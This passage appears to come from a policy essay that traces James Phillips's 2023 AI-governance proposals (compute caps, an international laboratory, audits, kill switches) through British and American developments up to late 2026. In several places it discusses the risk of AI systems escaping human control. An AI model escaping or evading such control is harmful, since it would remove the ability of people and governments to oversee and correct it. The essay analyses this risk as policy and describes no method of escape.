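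Phillips's examples of harm also support some of his remedies better than others. One was an AI that had proposed thousands of toxic chemicals, but it was a specialised system, and a cap aimed at the largest general models would probably not cover it. He also cited Amodei's testimony to the US Senate that language models could help with biological weapons, which is a better argument for audits and for limits on the biggest models.

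### The laboratory and MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), published on 13 October, two weeks before Phillips's article, set out a much more drastic plan for an international laboratory. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above 10^24 operations, which Miotti and Wasil describe as around the size of ChatGPT. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs, and would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans.

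Phillips wanted a laboratory with "multiple actors involved rather than a lone company", but never said it should be the only one. His call for audits before release implies that companies would keep building and selling new models, which MAGIC would forbid at the frontier. His cap is also vaguer, because he gave no number and wanted growth to become less "exponential", which might mean a limit that rises slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues expected their cap to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

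There is no sign that Phillips took his plan from theirs, and he had already argued for something like CERN in July. *Taking control* is closer to his list, with its compute limits and criticism of voluntary testing, but it cites a podcast from 26 October, so it is very unlikely to have influenced an article in an issue dated 28 October. More likely, people worried about the same problem proposed similar measures ahead of the same summit.

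Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside whether their plan was politically feasible, which was the question Phillips had put to Yudkowsky, but they do address verification. Advanced training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software, and they cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, perhaps only 30, could gather enough of them. They suggest starting with the United States and a few other countries that oversee most of the work. This weakens Phillips's July objection but does not refute it, because a large state determined to hide a data centre would be the hardest case, and China was the case he had raised.

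### From June to October

Phillips still held his central belief that a few companies should not control the technology and its oversight, and that an international public laboratory was part of the answer. But the tone towards the companies had hardened. The June report recommended that ministers seek their advice, and expressed the hope that Britain would have a "relatively less regulated AI ecosystem". It left a dedicated regulator to the medium term. In October Phillips accused the companies of resisting proper outside regulation, and wanted an independent assessor in time for the next generation of models. The report had called for labs to disclose large training runs, and he now suggested limiting such runs.

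Some of this may reflect different authorship more than a change of mind, since Phillips spoke only for himself in October and had already expressed alarm in his own March paper. The approaching summit also gave him a reason to ask for more than he expected to get.

The more surprising change is that Phillips proposed a worldwide cap on compute in October without mentioning China. In July he had told Yudkowsky that a halt would fail because neither side could check on the other. A cap has the same weakness, since a country could also break it in a secret laboratory. He might have meant the cap to begin with American and British companies, over which Western governments have legal power, but he didn't say so.

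## Newsletter, social media posts and the test of events, 2024 to 2026

Phillips has published little about AGI since his Spectator article of October 2023. The titles in his newsletter up to January 2026 are mostly about research institutions, the Covid inquiry and other public controversies. His longest interview, which Statecraft released on 5 September 2024, is about research agencies and the pandemic. This shift in subject does not show that he has changed his mind about AGI. He was campaigning over how to organise research in 2018, well before he wrote about AGI, so he may have gone back to his main interest.

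Social media doesn't fill the gap. The one post that Statecraft's interviewer mentions is about walking into Downing Street in April 2020, and the Bluesky account in Phillips's name only posts newsletter titles automatically.

### What he has said since 2023

Some of the later material still touches on AI and security. In *The scientific mission of Lovelace Labs*, an episode of the Anglofuturism podcast, Phillips and fellow scientist Laura Ryan discuss new laboratories that would avoid the problems they see in universities. One possible mission is "neuromorphic" AI, which models the brain more closely than today's systems do. This idea may have grown out of Phillips's wish in 2023 for governments to fund kinds of AI that companies neglected. But the show notes present it as a scientific opportunity and include nothing about safety or a date for AGI.

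The same conversation turned to engineered pandemics, which, according to the show notes, have become much easier to create. The number of people required "is trending towards one quite fast". Phillips recalled meetings in which officials insisted that something was impossible even though a ten-year-old paper showed that scientists had done it. This sounds much like the biosecurity meeting in Cummings's story, and suggests that the two men remember such meetings similarly.

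In a discussion of ARIA, Statecraft's interviewer also asked Phillips whether an agency outside the normal rules was in tension with democratic accountability. Phillips replied that he had often sat in meetings where everyone agreed that a rule meant to protect value for money would damage it. He called it "Potemkin-like" that they kept the rule anyway to show a parliamentary committee they had followed the process.

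That is a good defence of a research agency, where the worst likely outcome is wasted money, but it is much weaker for a laboratory that handles dangerous AI, and Phillips didn't offer it for one. But the Blair-Hague report proposed giving Sentinel ARIA's freedom. ARIA's ultimate safeguard is a minister's power to close it after ten years, which would be far too late if superintelligence arrived when Phillips feared.

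### Timing

Phillips wrote in March 2023 that we "may" build AGI within the decade. That deadline hasn't passed, but many people now expect AGI sooner. The Spectator Australia's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) reported in February that the leading companies were predicting AGI within two years, or by about the start of 2028. Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary, had predicted that AGI would arrive before the 2029 election. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia went further, saying many experts believed superintelligence could arrive within two to five years.

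Much of this evidence comes from the people Phillips originally relied on, which makes it awkward to use in his favour. He wrote in 2023 that the companies' predictions had usually been right. Ball (2026) disagrees in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators.

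In August 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that human-level intelligence could emerge within two to three years, a forecast Phillips left out of his article. That window closed in August 2026. Early that year Amodei was still writing that AI "better than humans at essentially everything" was at most a few years away. His forecast is hard to refute because he said only "could", but a minister who had planned around it would have been too early. A single miss doesn't prove Ball's "most", though it does count against "usually right".

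Even so, the British government now describes roughly the situation Phillips said it should prepare for. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, made a statement on 30 November that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham said it looked as if AI development might soon involve little or no human input. His office added that the leading models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is too strong, since Amodei, for one, had expected faster progress.

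### Security

Phillips complained in October 2023 that governments had no consensus on whether AI was a big risk. British politicians have since moved much closer to his view. By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers backed a Control AI campaign to treat superintelligence as a national security threat, the subject of Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). Burnham told a committee of MPs in November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Five days later Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, warned that AI could advance beyond human control, as The Intellectualist reported in *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

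The government's tone had changed only recently. The Spectator Australia reported that in early 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was boasting that she ran "the growth department". It also quoted Harry Law, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as saying that a government that really believed AGI would arrive before 2030 would treat it as a national emergency.

Phillips had told Yudkowsky that events drive politics more than reason does, and the timing of Burnham's speech fits that view. About a week before the speech, someone attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. But he also cited warnings from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI labs, so the attack may only have added urgency to a speech he already wanted to give.

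Phillips feared systems that their own makers could not control, a somewhat different danger from a cyberattack, and suggested "kill switches" so that a model could not escape and evolve by itself. The firmest measure in Burnham's statement was a cyber security bill, which would mostly protect the targets of an attack. It would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. For loss of control, Burnham offered four principles, or "guardrails", and a promise of new international standards.

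The gap matters because current safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to an AI Security Institute assessment reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, Phillips has less reason to hope that researchers can learn safety from weaker systems, because the lessons may stop applying when people need them most.

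On China, Metreweli proposed crisis hotlines. These are less ambitious than the shared laboratory that Phillips discussed with Yudkowsky, but neither side needs to verify anything before using one.

### Democratic control

Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", a statement that would fit in Phillips's 2023 paper. A government needs expertise, capacity and legal power to do that, and Britain has made very uneven progress on the three.

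Phillips's proposals succeeded on expertise, since Britain now has something like the state research arm he asked for. Henry de Zoete, a former Downing Street adviser on AI, told The Spectator Australia that the AI Security Institute had given Britain the best technical team of any Western government. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits the institute with giving the country international standing "that capital cannot buy". De Zoete has reason to praise policies he worked on, but even critics of the government tend to exempt the institute from their criticism.

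The institute has little legal power and tests models when companies agree to it. In November Burnham "asked" developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He announced no law that would make them accept it or let the institute stop a release. Labour had promised binding rules for frontier companies but had introduced no bill by December 2025, which prompted the article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). So Phillips's complaint in 2023 that regulation relied on the companies' goodwill still holds. In 2026 Anthropic reportedly decided to withhold a model from the institute, which is the sort of thing he was worried about.

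Capacity is harder to judge because the government is spending large sums, though often for other purposes. The Budget put another £500 million into a package that covers tests of frontier AI, but also cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government set aside a separate £500 million for the Sovereign AI programme, which invests in British AI start-ups and buys from them. The programme came out of the plan that ministers responded to in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and in February 2026 it had not yet invested anything.

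Even a successful fund of this kind would not give ministers what Phillips asked of Sentinel, which was insight into a model at a company like OpenAI and a say over its release. Its stakes in start-ups might earn money, keep companies in Britain and provide some independence. In early 2026 an American guest warned a minister over dinner that other countries could turn off key technology in a crisis if Britain lacked sovereign capability. That capability requires computers as well as companies, and Britain's data centres had a total capacity of 1.8 gigawatts in 2025, while American firms were building single sites of 5 gigawatts.

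The Tony Blair Institute, which published the 2023 report, has lowered its ambitions too. In a later report, with Keegan McBride as lead author, it argued that Britain "cannot and should not try to compete" in training frontier models and should concentrate on using AI widely. Sentinel was never meant to sell AI, so this doesn't strictly contradict the plan for it. But Sentinel was supposed to stay close to the cutting edge, which is very difficult for a country that has given up on building frontier models.

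Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He abolished the science and technology department and created an "AI Taskforce" under Lord Vallance, separate from the 2023 taskforce. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Coleman and Lawrence welcome the new body but want it to concentrate on giving Britain leverage. Having the prime minister chair the committee resembles the direct line to Downing Street that the Blair-Hague report recommended. It makes decisions faster, but adds no power to enforce them on a company in California.

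Phillips knows some of the people involved. Vallance took part in the 2020 meeting where Phillips's argument on Covid testing was accepted, and later helped set up ARIA. Matt Clifford, who wrote Labour's AI plan, chairs ARIA, and Phillips told Statecraft that Clifford and others sometimes ask for his input on the agency. But there is no sign that he influenced the AI plan or anything Burnham announced.

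### A company asks for tougher powers

In November 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that governments be able to block risky training. This power would go further than the pre-release audits Phillips wanted, because governments could use it before a dangerous model exists. If it bound every lab, it would also ease competitive pressure, since no lab would fall behind by stopping alone. The proposal makes Phillips's claim that AI firms were "not keen on proper outside regulation" outdated, at least for Anthropic.

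He would still have good reason to be suspicious. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", a phrase Phillips used about AI companies in 2023. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that suit it, and only a government with its own experts can distinguish the sincerity from the self-interest.

For now this is only a proposal. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that evaluation of frontier models in the United States is also voluntary. If Congress passed such a law, Washington would hold most of the power to block training, because most of the leading labs are American. That would satisfy Phillips's demand that elected governments decide, but British voters would then depend on an American president instead of American companies.

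### The case for prohibition

Other campaigners think all of this is too weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI whose warnings Phillips had quoted two years earlier, both signed.

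This is a narrower demand than Yudkowsky's, because companies could keep building AI that falls short of superintelligence. It also overlaps with the Blair-Hague report, which accepted that highly capable agents might prove too dangerous to develop at all. But a prohibition forbids superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe, while Phillips would let development continue under audits, a possible cap on compute and an international laboratory. The objection about verification that he raised in his conversation with Yudkowsky applies just as much to a ban on superintelligence alone, and perhaps more, because inspectors would have to find a secret system and also work out how capable it was.

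Supporters of a ban have a good answer in Burnham's own words. If humans must always keep control, and the government's experts have no reliable proof that they could control much more powerful systems, then nobody should build those systems until that proof exists. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion, and Phillips did not draw it in 2023, although he accepted much the same premise.
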